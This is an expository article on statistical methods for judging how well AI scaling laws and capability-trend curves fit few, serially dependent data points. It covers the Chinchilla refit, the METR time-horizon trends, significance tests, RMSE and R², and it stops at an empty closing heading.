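# Judging the fit of AI scaling laws and capability trends from few, serially dependent points

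## What is fitted, and why the points are few and dependent

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), the amount of training text or the total computation. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the performance of each, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a model that would cost too much to train on a guess. For capability trends, evaluators score AI models as companies release them, fit a curve of score against release date, and extend it to later dates. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and capability trends are now used in investment decisions and in arguments over AI policy.

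Statisticians have standard ways of judging how well a curve fits, but most of them work best with many points whose errors are independent. Scaling laws and capability trends seldom meet either condition. Many are fitted to a few dozen points, some to fewer than ten, and when one point lies above the curve, its neighbours often do too.

### Two kinds of curve

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained over 400 language models and then built a larger one, Chinchilla, to the recipe they had derived. The law gives a model's loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen:

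L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of model parameters and D the number of training tokens. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, describes the three terms as errors that add up. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with infinite data and computation. A/N^α is the error due to having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the error due to having finite data. The law therefore has five free parameters to fit: E, A, B, α and β.

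Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, set aside five outliers, and fitted the rest. They obtained L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the terms are about 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. The constant E makes up about 92% of the loss at that scale.

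Each measured pair of scale and result is a calibration point, and its residual is the measured value minus the value on the fitted curve. Fitting means making the residuals small. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual procedure in detail. The analyst takes residuals between the logarithms of the measured and fitted losses, starts a search from many different guesses at the five parameters, and keeps the set with the lowest total penalty. The penalty (the Huber loss) grows with the square of a small residual but only in proportion to a large one, which limits how far a single bad run can pull the curve.

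Evaluators of finished models fit two other kinds of curve. The first is a success curve over task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses curves of the form ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t, where p is the probability that an AI model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t. The length at which p falls to 50% is the model's time horizon. The second is a trend over release dates, most often a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, with two parameters, a level and a slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the success curves don't use release dates. Evaluators estimate the horizons first and plot them against time afterwards.

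So each calibration point in such a trend is itself estimated by a fit, and the estimate can be rough. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That March, METR corrected a mistake in its estimation procedure.

### Why the points are few

Scaling laws are fitted to few points mainly because training is expensive, and each point needs at least one training run, or a good part of one. Many of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed did not give the number of points behind their laws. The rest used from 4 to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved models above 2 billion parameters.

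A single point can also require many training runs. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes with up to nine token budgets each, which allows at most 54 combinations of N and D. For each combination, they tried at least 15 pairings of two training settings, learning rate and batch size. They used only the lowest loss from each combination to fit the law, which leaves at most 54 points.

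The number of points in a capability trend depends on what companies release. METR needs about a thousand task attempts and at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, and it skips some releases. Old points can also drop out. When METR rebuilt its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available, and only 11 of the 14 counted as state of the art. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion of faster progress from 2024 onwards rested on six data points. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a trend line to ten GPT models and projects it to the end of 2030.

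The degrees of freedom, the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters, matter more than the number of points alone. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so it takes at least a third to show that the line fits badly. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 points and five parameters, hence 235 degrees of freedom. A straight trend through six models has four. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes one exponent from the first three points of a curve, which leaves one degree of freedom. Its error bar comes from the bootstrap, which refits the curve to random resamples of the points and measures how much the exponent varies. The paper calls the bootstrap with three points "essentially degenerate", because the fit could barely vary, and adds a fourth point for the error bar alone.

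Extra points narrow the estimates less when changes in some parameters can offset changes in others. Even with 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2085 with a standard error of 1293. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the lowest attainable penalty. At 300 times the training range, the two fits differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

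### Noise, and what makes neighbouring residuals alike

To tell whether a residual is measurement noise or a sign that the curve is wrong, an analyst needs to know how large the noise is. The noise floor is the spread of results when the same training run or evaluation is repeated with only the random seed changed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) separates two sources of error in a measured loss, the finite set of validation text and the variation between seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues measured both for a 50-million-parameter model by training it with five seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027, of which the finite validation set contributed only about 0.0006, and the seed-to-seed part grew up to threefold at higher learning rates or smaller batches. *Pre-training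 under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on much less text.

Benchmark scores can be much noisier. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracies of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, and they still varied substantially when only the initial weights changed and the data order stayed fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating training with different seeds to measuring one object twice to learn the ruler's precision. It had been reporting differences between training recipes that were too small for its measurements to resolve.

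Repeating a run with a new seed takes as much compute as adding a new point, so a researcher on a fixed budget may skip repeats. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) trained one model per combination of N and D, all with seed 42. The results still contain seed noise, but nobody can estimate its size from a single seed.

If independent noise were the only source of error, residuals would fall above or below the curve like coin tosses. Serial dependence, also called autocorrelation, means that the residuals of neighbouring points are correlated when the points are ordered by scale, training step or release date. Dependent points usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent points that would carry as much information. Nguyen and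 Fithian write that the assumption that all task attempts in METR's data are independent, given the task lengths, is "certainly wrong", though they add that this doesn't necessarily make the success curves wrong. The dependence in scaling laws and capability trends has four main sources.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through a training run. Each later checkpoint grows out of the earlier one, so a chance deviation in the loss tends to persist. Researchers use checkpoints because collecting them takes little extra compute. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) fits its law to losses recorded while training just four sizes of model, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) collects 200 to 800 checkpoints for its fits. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends the practice because laws fitted to whole training curves can predict losses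 well. Li and colleagues found that checkpoints sometimes gave more stable fits, depending on other choices in the analysis. Even when checkpoints improve a fit, 800 of them are not 800 independent measurements. The OpenEuroLLM data have a milder form of this dependence. Shorter token budgets branch off from longer runs, so points for different budgets can share much of their training.

Successive models from one developer may share data, methods and sometimes weights, so whatever puts one model above the trend may also put the next one above it. Of the ten GPT models in the trend line mentioned above, five have GPT-4 in their name. Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected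 from their accuracy alone.

**Shared test items.** All the models in a trend attempt largely the same tasks, so a flaw in one task can push several scores in the same direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the strongest models' horizons are probably too high together. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in 79 families, and tasks within a family behave alike. Adding benchmarks also adds less evidence than the number of scores suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) regressed the scores of 19 models on release date for five benchmarks. The residuals on one benchmark correlated with those on another at 0.71 on average, so the 95 scores carry much less information than 95 independent observations would.

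**A curve of the wrong shape.** A curve is misspecified when its shape differs from the true relation. Its residuals then stay positive along one stretch and negative along the next, even when the measurements are exact and independent. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula, the residuals rose with the amount of data for small models and fell with it for large ones. They concluded that model size and data interact, whereas the formula adds their effects. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar misfit in the time-horizon data. The success curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of human time increases, but difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A better curve removes this kind of dependence, but not the dependence caused by shared checkpoints or shared tasks.

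### Eight runs without noise

A small artificial example makes it possible to compare the criteria on the same numbers. Take eight training runs, numbered x = 0 to 7, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and let their losses follow

L = 1.7 + 2.0·10^(−0.15x)

exactly. The irreducible loss is 1.7. The smallest run has 2.0 of loss on top of that, and every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of whatever remains of the 2.0. This is the Chinchilla formula with N and D rolled into one quantity, and real curves have the same form: for the best use of a given compute budget C, Ajroldi and colleagues obtained L = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084).

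Suppose an analyst who does not know about the 1.7 assumes a pure power law, L = K·C^(−γ). Taking logarithms makes this a straight line, which ordinary least squares can fit in one step. Li and colleagues found this shortcut very common in the literature but advise against it in general, because the logarithm also changes the distribution of the errors. That problem does not arise here, because the points have no errors. The fitted line is ln L = 1.2241 − 0.0952x.

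| x | L | ln L | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7000 | 1.3083 | 1.2241 | +0.084 |
| 1 | 3.1159 | 1.1365 | 1.1289 | +0.008 |
| 2 | 2.7024 | 0.9941 | 1.0337 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 2.4096 | 0.8795 | 0.9385 | −0.059 |
| 4 | 2.2024 | 0.7895 | 0.8434 | −0.054 |
| 5 | 2.0557 | 0.7206 | 0.7482 | −0.028 |
| 6 | 1.9518 | 0.6687 | 0.6530 | +0.016 |
| 7 | 1.8783 | 0.6303 | 0.5578 | +0.073 |

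A residual of +0.084 on this scale means that the measured loss is about 9% above the line, and −0.059 that it is about 6% below. The residuals are positive for the first two points, negative for the next four and positive for the last two. The data contain no noise, so this whole pattern comes from leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit. If 1.7 is subtracted from every loss before taking logarithms, the points lie exactly on the line ln(L − 1.7) = 0.693 − 0.345x, and all eight residuals are zero. Without the subtraction, ln L falls by 0.172 over the first step and by only 0.038 over the last, so a straight line cannot fit all the points. The omission also makes the fitted slope too shallow. A fall of 0.0952 per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent γ of about 0.041, while the true exponent is 0.15 for the part of the loss that compute can reduce.

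Fitting the line's two parameters to eight points leaves six degrees of freedom. Real runs would add noise, but at the level that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, it would shift ln L by only about 0.001 at these losses.

Whether the line fits depends on what the analyst wants to know. A significance test assesses whether residuals like these would be rare if a stated hypothesis were true, for instance that they are independent noise around the line. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared residual, measures how far a typical point lies from the line. An analyst who sets an error tolerance, a margin chosen before the fit, can check whether a prediction is close enough for some purpose, preferably at a withheld point, one kept out of the fit for the test. Plotting the residuals in order lets the analyst see whether they have a shape, which would mean that the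 line misses a pattern in the data.

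## Significance tests as the judge of a fit

In a significance test of a hypothesis, the analyst calculates a p-value, which is how often data at least as extreme as those measured would occur if the hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 5%.

The main attraction of this procedure is its stated error rate. If the test's assumptions hold, an analyst who keeps to the 5% threshold will reject a true hypothesis one time in twenty, whatever result they hoped for. Nobody can state a comparable rate for judging a graph by eye. A test also adds up small deviations across all the points, so it can expose a misfit too slight to see on a plot, as happened with the best-known scaling law.

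### The error in the Chinchilla parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues reported the parameters of the Chinchilla law as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues used a likelihood ratio test, which compares a free fit with a restricted one, to check whether the 240 runs they had recovered were compatible with these values.

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability density they give to the measured data. Calculating it requires a probability distribution for the residuals. Besiroglu and colleagues derived one from the Huber penalty, so that a smaller penalty means a higher likelihood, and gave it an adjustable width. They then maximised the likelihood twice. In the free fit, they varied all five parameters and the width, and the log-likelihood reached 879.77. In the restricted fit, they varied only the width and fixed the five parameters at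 the values of Hoffmann and colleagues. They used more precise parameter values than the printed ones, taken from comments in the source files of the Hoffmann paper. The log-likelihood of this fit was 837.78.

A free fit can never do worse than a restricted one, because its parameters can take the restricted values. The test therefore checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Wilks proved in 1938 that if the restricted values are true and the sample is large, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters held fixed. Here five parameters are fixed, and twice the difference is 83.98. A chi-square variable with five degrees of freedom exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time, and it exceeds 83.98 with probability 1.22 × 10^−16.

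The printed, rounded values fit far worse still, with a log-likelihood of 562.25. The paper's text gives them a p-value below 10^−235, but the log-likelihoods it reports imply one of about 10^−134, which leads to the same decision.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the misfit to rounding and to an incomplete search for the best parameters. Rounding the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term of the law by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. That adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss, more than ten times the spread between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. The search was incomplete because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it. This made each improvement so small that the optimizer, the program that carries out the search, stopped before reaching the minimum, as the original team later confirmed.

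Rounding accounts for most of the gap in likelihood. Once it is undone, Besiroglu and colleagues write, the residuals no longer look strikingly different from those of the best fit. An analyst who relied on the plot would probably have attributed the whole gap to rounding. But the remaining error had large practical consequences. With the unrounded parameters of Hoffmann and colleagues, the most efficient training uses about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted law gives about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla and that their two other methods supported. On the web page for the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that many earlier results based on the published law may need revising, including some from their own organisation, Epoch AI.

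The early stop also explains why the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, and because the optimizer hardly moved from its starting values, nearly every refit gave the same answer. They put the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gave an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing that interval fiftyfold would take 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 instead of 240. The replication's abstract gives the number as over 600,000, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

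Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the two sets of parameters directly, using 4,000 bootstrap refits to measure how far the estimates vary together, and got a p-value below 10^−48. The likelihood ratio test of the same unrounded parameters gave about 10^−16. Both calculations rest on large-sample approximations that become unreliable so far out in the tail, so it is safer to read either p-value only as "very small".

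The data are also somewhat uncertain. The published figure used only 256 colours for the loss, which limits the accuracy of each recovered value to about 0.01, and its vertical axis has no tick marks, so the model sizes are slightly uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on a correct reconstruction, but the confirmation from the original team makes this much less of a worry. The test rejected one set of numbers in the Chinchilla formula but did not assess the formula itself, since both fits used it.

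### Residuals against a known noise floor

A chi-square test of the residuals can assess the formula without a rival fit, but it needs a separately measured noise floor. The analyst divides each residual by the standard deviation of the noise, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the curve is right and the noise is independent and normally distributed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with the same number of degrees of freedom as the fit, and should be close to that number. A much larger sum means the residuals are too big to be noise.

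In the eight-run example, the squared residuals of the straight line add up to 0.0214. With a noise floor of 0.001 in ln L, the chi-square sum is about 21,400. The 5% threshold for six degrees of freedom is 12.6, so the analyst rejects the line. The noise floor would have to be about 0.041, or 4% of the loss, for the line to pass. A likelihood ratio test also rejects the line, because adding the irreducible loss to the fit lowers the sum from 21,400 to zero with only one extra parameter.

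The test works only if the noise floor is estimated from something other than the residuals. Suppose the analyst has no repeated runs and estimates the noise variance from the scatter around the line, dividing the sum of squared residuals, 0.0214, by the six degrees of freedom. The chi-square sum is then exactly 6, its expected value, and would be 6 for any other two-parameter curve, however bad the fit. Researchers who train every model with one seed therefore cannot use this test.

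Even five seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If the losses vary normally from seed to seed, the 0.0027 that Ajroldi and colleagues measured has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0016 to 0.0078. The sum is divided by the square of the noise, so using the upper end of the interval would make it about eight times smaller. That reduction matters a great deal for a sum of 30 but not for one of 21,400.

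### Durbin–Watson: are neighbouring residuals alike?

The chi-square sum stays the same if the residuals trade places, so it takes no account of their order. The Durbin–Watson test works the other way round. It uses the order of the residuals and does not need a noise floor. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *auditor*, a description of a software package for checking models, give the statistic as

DW = Σ(r_i − r_(i−1))² / Σr_i²

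where r_i is the i-th residual, the upper sum runs from the second point to the last and the lower one runs over all the points. If neighbouring residuals are unrelated, their squared difference is on average about twice the square of a single residual, and the statistic is near 2. If neighbours resemble each other, the differences are small and the statistic falls towards 0. If they tend to have opposite signs, it rises towards 4.

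The differences between successive residuals for the eight runs are −0.077, −0.047, −0.019, +0.005, +0.026, +0.043 and +0.057. Their squares add up to 0.0143. Dividing this by 0.0214, the sum of the squared residuals, gives a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.67.

The critical value of the Durbin-Watson statistic depends on how the points are spaced along the horizontal axis, so the usual tables give two bounds. The analyst rejects the hypothesis that the errors are uncorrelated if the statistic is below the lower bound, and does not reject it if the statistic is above the upper bound. Between the bounds, the test is inconclusive. *The Durbin-Watson Test for Serial Correlation with Extreme Sample Sizes* (White and Savin, 1977) extended the tables to cover samples of 6 to 200 points. For eight points and one explanatory variable, the 5% bounds reproduced in *Durbin-Watson Significance Tables* are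 0.763 and 1.332. The value of 0.67 is below the lower bound, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the bounds are 0.497 and 1.003, so the test is inconclusive.

With so few points, the inconclusive zone widens quickly as the analyst adds terms to the curve. For eight points, it runs from 0.559 to 1.777 with two explanatory variables and from 0.367 to 2.287 with three. A statistic of 0.67 would be inconclusive in both cases. The tables also assume a linear regression with a constant term, but the five-parameter Chinchilla formula is nonlinear.

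In *The Durbin-Watson Test*, the formal alternative is that each error equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. The statistic reacts to a bend in the same way as to correlated noise, so the test rejects here even though the eight runs have no errors. An analyst who took the rejection literally would wrongly conclude that errors carry over from one run to the next.

The same handout gives the approximation DW ≈ 2(1 − r₁), where r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. For DW = 0.67, this gives a correlation of about 0.67, but the correlation calculated directly is only 0.38. The two differ because the approximation ignores the ends of the series, which is harmless with hundreds of points, but here the first and last residuals are the two largest.

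### Runs of residuals with the same sign

A still simpler check uses only the signs of the residuals. A run here is an unbroken stretch of residuals with the same sign, not a training run. Too few runs suggest that neighbouring residuals are alike. The signs in the example are + + − − − − + +, which makes three runs.

Four plus and four minus signs can be arranged in 70 orders, all equally likely if the signs are independent. Two of the orders have two runs and six have three. The probability of three runs or fewer is 8/70, or 0.11, so the test doesn't reject the line at the 5% level. Many programs replace this count with a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate for small samples, according to the manual for the statistics package Stata. Here the approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.06, little more than half the exact value.

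The test fails to reject partly because it doesn't take into account the size of the residuals, but mostly because eight points are too few for it. For example, six residuals, three positive and three negative, can occur in 20 orders. The two most extreme orders are three plus signs followed by three minus signs, and the reverse. The smallest possible p-value for the one-sided test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so it cannot reject at the 5% level whatever the order.

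The test is even weaker for a line fitted by least squares. A straight trend through six or eight AI models will always pass the one-sided test at the 5% level, whatever the true relation looks like. Least squares forces the residuals to add up to zero and to have no remaining linear trend, so they must change sign at least twice and form at least three runs. Exactly n orderings of a given set of n signs have three runs or fewer, so the smallest possible p-value is 6/20 = 0.30 for six points and 8/70 = 0.11 for eight. The example has the fewest runs possible and still passes. Rejection at 5% first becomes possible with ten points, where the smallest p-value is 10/252, or 0.04.

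With larger samples, counting sign changes in the residuals can be nearly as efficient as the Durbin–Watson test. *Relative Efficiency of Count of Sign Changes for Assessing Residual Autoregression* (1970) reports this result for 100 random samples of 40 points. But in later simulations, reported in *The Runs Test for Autocorrelated Errors* (Huitema, McKean and Zhao, 1996), the runs test had markedly asymmetrical error rates on regression models with 12 to 100 points.

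Not everyone defines a run the same way. Gosiewska and Biecek define it as a series of rising or falling values. The eight residuals fall until x = 3 and then rise, which makes two such runs. Only 254 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight different values have two or fewer, so the p-value is about 0.006. Two tests with the same name therefore give p-values of 0.11 and 0.006 on the same residuals. The 5% error rate holds only if the analyst picks the test before seeing the residuals, not if the analyst tries both tests and Durbin–Watson and then reports whichever suits the argument.

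### What it means when a test does not reject

With few points, a significance test often has low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a wrong curve. The sign test on eight points is an extreme case. Failure to reject a curve is evidence for it only if the test would probably have rejected a wrong one.

In the example, the chi-square test loses power quickly as measurement noise grows. With a noise floor of 0.001, the test is practically certain to reject the straight line, which is wrong. If each measurement instead had independent noise of 0.05 in the logarithm, about 5%, and the analyst knew this, the test would reject the line in about 56% of repetitions. Capability trends can be noisier than that. METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, read as a 95% interval, corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.37 in the logarithm of the horizon. If eight horizons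 had errors of that size and a bend like the one in the example, the test would reject a straight line about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the line were exactly right.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) test whether quantities such as city populations or earthquake intensities follow a power law. They fit the power law by maximum likelihood and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, refit the law to each and measure each gap in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real one. They rule out the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

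Clauset and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial samples from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution. Up to about 100 observations, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not rule out a power law even for the log-normal and exponential samples. A high p-value in this test counts in favour of the power law, but they warn against trusting it when the sample is small.

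This framework does not apply directly to scaling laws, although researchers sometimes cite it as the standard for every kind of power law. It deals with probability distributions, which describe how often values of each size occur, whereas a scaling law relates two measured quantities, such as compute and loss. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) distinguishes the two kinds of law, giving city sizes as an example of the first and the relation between a city's population and its economic output as an example of the second. *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (Shalizi, 2007) tells readers to test a distribution with a statistic meant for distributions, not one for regression curves. Conversely, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the eight losses would be meaningless, because the experimenter largely determined those losses by choosing the eight compute budgets.

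Clauset and colleagues object to using least squares on logarithmic axes to draw lines through histograms. Their objection does not by itself discredit a line through measured losses, and their idea of generating artificial data is useful for testing one. An analyst can simulate runs from the fitted curve with realistic noise, refit the curve each time, and see how often the artificial residuals are as large or as orderly as the real ones. This removes the need for large-sample approximations and for tables that have inconclusive zones, but the test's power is still limited by the information in the points.

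Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Altmann observes that large databases invariably make deviations from statistical laws significant, and this almost certainly applies to scaling laws, since they are approximations. The same slightly wrong curve may pass with eight points and fail with 800. A developer cannot tell from either result whether the curve is accurate enough to plan a training run. That depends on the size of the deviation, so an equivalence test, which requires the analyst to show that the error is small, is more suitable.

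### What a rejection actually rejects

Most significance tests of a fit jointly test whether the curve is right and whether the errors are independent. A small p-value is evidence against the combination, but doesn't show which part is false. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) points out that people normally report a rejection as though it concerned only the statistical law being tested.

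To separate the two, Gerlach and Altmann generated data for which H1 is true and H2 is false. Their program produces a chain of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. At each step, it has a 1% chance of proposing a fresh draw from a power law, and otherwise it proposes a close neighbour of the current number. A rule for accepting or rejecting proposals ensures that in the long run the numbers follow the power law exactly, with an exponent of 1.5. The numbers are still strongly correlated, because the chain usually stays in one neighbourhood for a while before it jumps.

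The test of Clauset and colleagues, applied at the 5% level to correlated data, rejected the true law much more than 5% of the time even in small samples, and almost always in large ones. Correlated observations have a smaller effective sample size, so they stray further from the law by chance. The test compares them with artificial samples of the same size whose observations are independent, which makes the chance deviations look too large. The estimated exponents also varied more than the usual formulas allow for.

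As a remedy, Gerlach and Altmann shuffle the observations, draw subsamples of different sizes and apply the ordinary test to each. From the original sequence, they estimate how far apart two observations must be before their correlation is indistinguishable from that of shuffled data. They divide the number of observations by this distance to get an effective sample size, and use the test result for subsamples of about that size. In the artificial chain of 100,000 numbers, the distance was 407, which gave an effective sample size of 245. The rejection rate then fell to the nominal 5%.

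They repeated the exercise on four real data sets, and the usual test had rejected the proposed law in every one. For the magnitudes of 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California, the estimated distance was 791 observations, which leaves only about 75 effective ones, and the test no longer rejected the law. The rejection also disappeared for the gaps between occurrences of "the" in *Moby Dick*. The result for word frequencies in *Ulysses* was uncertain. For the number of connections per node in a network of internet systems, the test still rejected the power law after the data were thinned. So dependence can explain some rejections, but not necessarily all of them.

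The likelihood ratio test of a curve, like significance tests of distributions, treats every point as new evidence. Suppose an analyst tests one extra parameter and gets a statistic of 3.0, for a p-value of 0.08. Entering every point twice doubles the statistic to 6.0 and lowers the p-value to 0.014, although nobody has measured anything new. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run can inflate the statistic in the same way, even though they are not exact copies.

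Gerlach and Altmann also show how to draw a conclusion when the effective sample size is unknown: calculate how strong the dependence would have to be to overturn the result, then judge whether that is plausible. For the earthquakes, the rejection would stand only if magnitudes became independent within about 100 observations, or 20 days. The same reasoning applies to the Chinchilla parameters. The statistic of 83.98 would fall to the 5% threshold of 11.07 if the 240 points carried as much information as about 32 independent ones. Dependence that strong seems unlikely because the points come from separately trained models, so the rejection of the published parameters appears to survive this check too.

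Dependence can have the opposite effect on the chi-square test against a noise floor, making it reject too rarely. A fitted line partly follows a slow drift in the errors, which makes the residuals smaller. With eight evenly spaced points and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors (0.25 at two steps, and so on), the expected chi-square sum for a correct line is about 3.8 instead of 6. A wrong curve is then more likely to pass. So an analyst who knows only that the points are dependent cannot assume that requiring a smaller p-value is safer.

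Thinning suits records with thousands of observations, but a scaling law fitted to eight runs has too few to discard any. Thinning also requires an estimate of the dependence, which for a fitted curve would have to come from the residuals. In the eight-run example, the residuals' correlation of 0.38 is entirely due to the bend. An analyst who mistook it for dependence and kept every other run would have four points left, too few for the published Durbin–Watson tables, which start at six.

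## RMSE and other measures of average error

Entering every run twice can make a test result significant, but it doesn't change how far the curve lies from the points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures that distance:

RMSE = √(Σr_i² / n)

Here r_i is the residual of the i-th point and n is the number of points. For the straight line through the eight runs, the squared residuals add up to 0.0214, so the RMSE is √(0.0214/8), or 0.052 in ln L. A typical run lies about 5% above or below the line.

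The RMSE is in the units of the result, so a developer can compare it with quantities they care about. Between the last two of the eight runs, a tenfold increase in compute lowers ln L by only 0.038. The line's typical error is larger than that, so the line is a poor guide to whether the next tenfold increase is worth paying for. A p-value would not show this. The RMSE also requires no null hypothesis or assumption about how the residuals are distributed. Even when residuals are serially dependent, it correctly describes how far the curve misses the measured points, and an analyst can use it to rank curves fitted to the same data.

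A fitted curve partly follows the noise in the points, so the residuals tend to be smaller than the measurement errors. If the curve has the right shape and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the squared residuals add up to about (n − p)σ², where p is the number of fitted parameters. Analysts therefore often divide this sum by n − p, the degrees of freedom, instead of n. For the eight runs, this corrected RMSE is √(0.0214/6), or 0.060.

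Without the correction, the RMSE falls towards zero as the number of fitted parameters approaches the number of points. For a correct five-parameter law, the expected RMSE is about 99% of the noise level with 240 runs, 61% with eight and 41% with six. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point has an RMSE of zero, however noisy the points are.

The correction assumes that errors are independent. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the corrected RMSE of a line fitted to eight points underestimates the noise by about 20%, even when the true trend is linear.

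An RMSE alone cannot show whether a curve is wrong. If the noise floor is 0.001, an RMSE of 0.052 means that the line misses the runs by about fifty times the noise. If the noise floor is 0.06, a correct line would have about the same RMSE. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.37 in the logarithm, so an RMSE of 0.3 for a trend through eight horizons with similar standard errors would give no reason to doubt the trend. An RMSE far below the noise floor is also concerning, because it suggests that the curve is fitting the noise.

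### Why R² is nearly always high

R² compares the curve's squared error with that of a flat line drawn at the average result:

R² = 1 − Σr_i² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the i-th measured result and ȳ is the average of all the results. In the example, the flat line has a total squared error of 0.402, so R² is 1 − 0.0214/0.402, or 0.95. The fitted line has the wrong shape, and its exponent of 0.041 is less than a third of the true 0.15, even though many readers would take an R² of 0.95 as proof of a good fit.

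Nobody seriously doubts that compute affects loss, so it is easy to do better than the flat line. For any eight evenly spaced results that never rise and are not all equal, the best-fitting straight line has an R² of at least one third. If the loss is constant for four runs, then drops once and stays there for the other four, R² is 0.76, even though the data form a step rather than a sloping line. Losses that fall a little with every run usually have a much higher R².

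R² can rise even as the fit gets worse in other ways. If the analyst keeps only the last four of the eight runs, R² rises to 0.98 and the RMSE falls to 0.008, but the fitted exponent falls to 0.023, further from the truth than before. The curve bends less over the shorter range, so a straight line follows it more closely there, but the line's slope is less representative of the whole curve.

### The Huber loss on log residuals

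Scaling laws are usually fitted by minimizing the Huber loss, which Mlodozeniec and Frei define for a log residual r as r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise. The usual δ is 0.001, or about 0.1% of the model's loss. Most residuals in a poor fit are much larger than that, so the average Huber loss is practically the average absolute residual multiplied by 0.001.

For the least-squares line through the eight runs, the average Huber loss is 0.0000445. Dividing by 0.001 gives an average absolute residual of about 4.5%, which is easier to interpret. The Huber loss limits the influence of large residuals even when they don't come from failed training runs. In the example, the largest residuals are at the two ends and are the clearest evidence that the line should bend.

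The choice of error measure affects the fitted scaling law. The *(Mis)Fitting* survey refitted three sets of training runs with squared error, absolute error, and the Huber loss with and without logarithms. Changing the measure altered the laws less than changing most other choices did, but the model size they implied was best for a given amount of compute still varied widely.

### Ranking curves by average error

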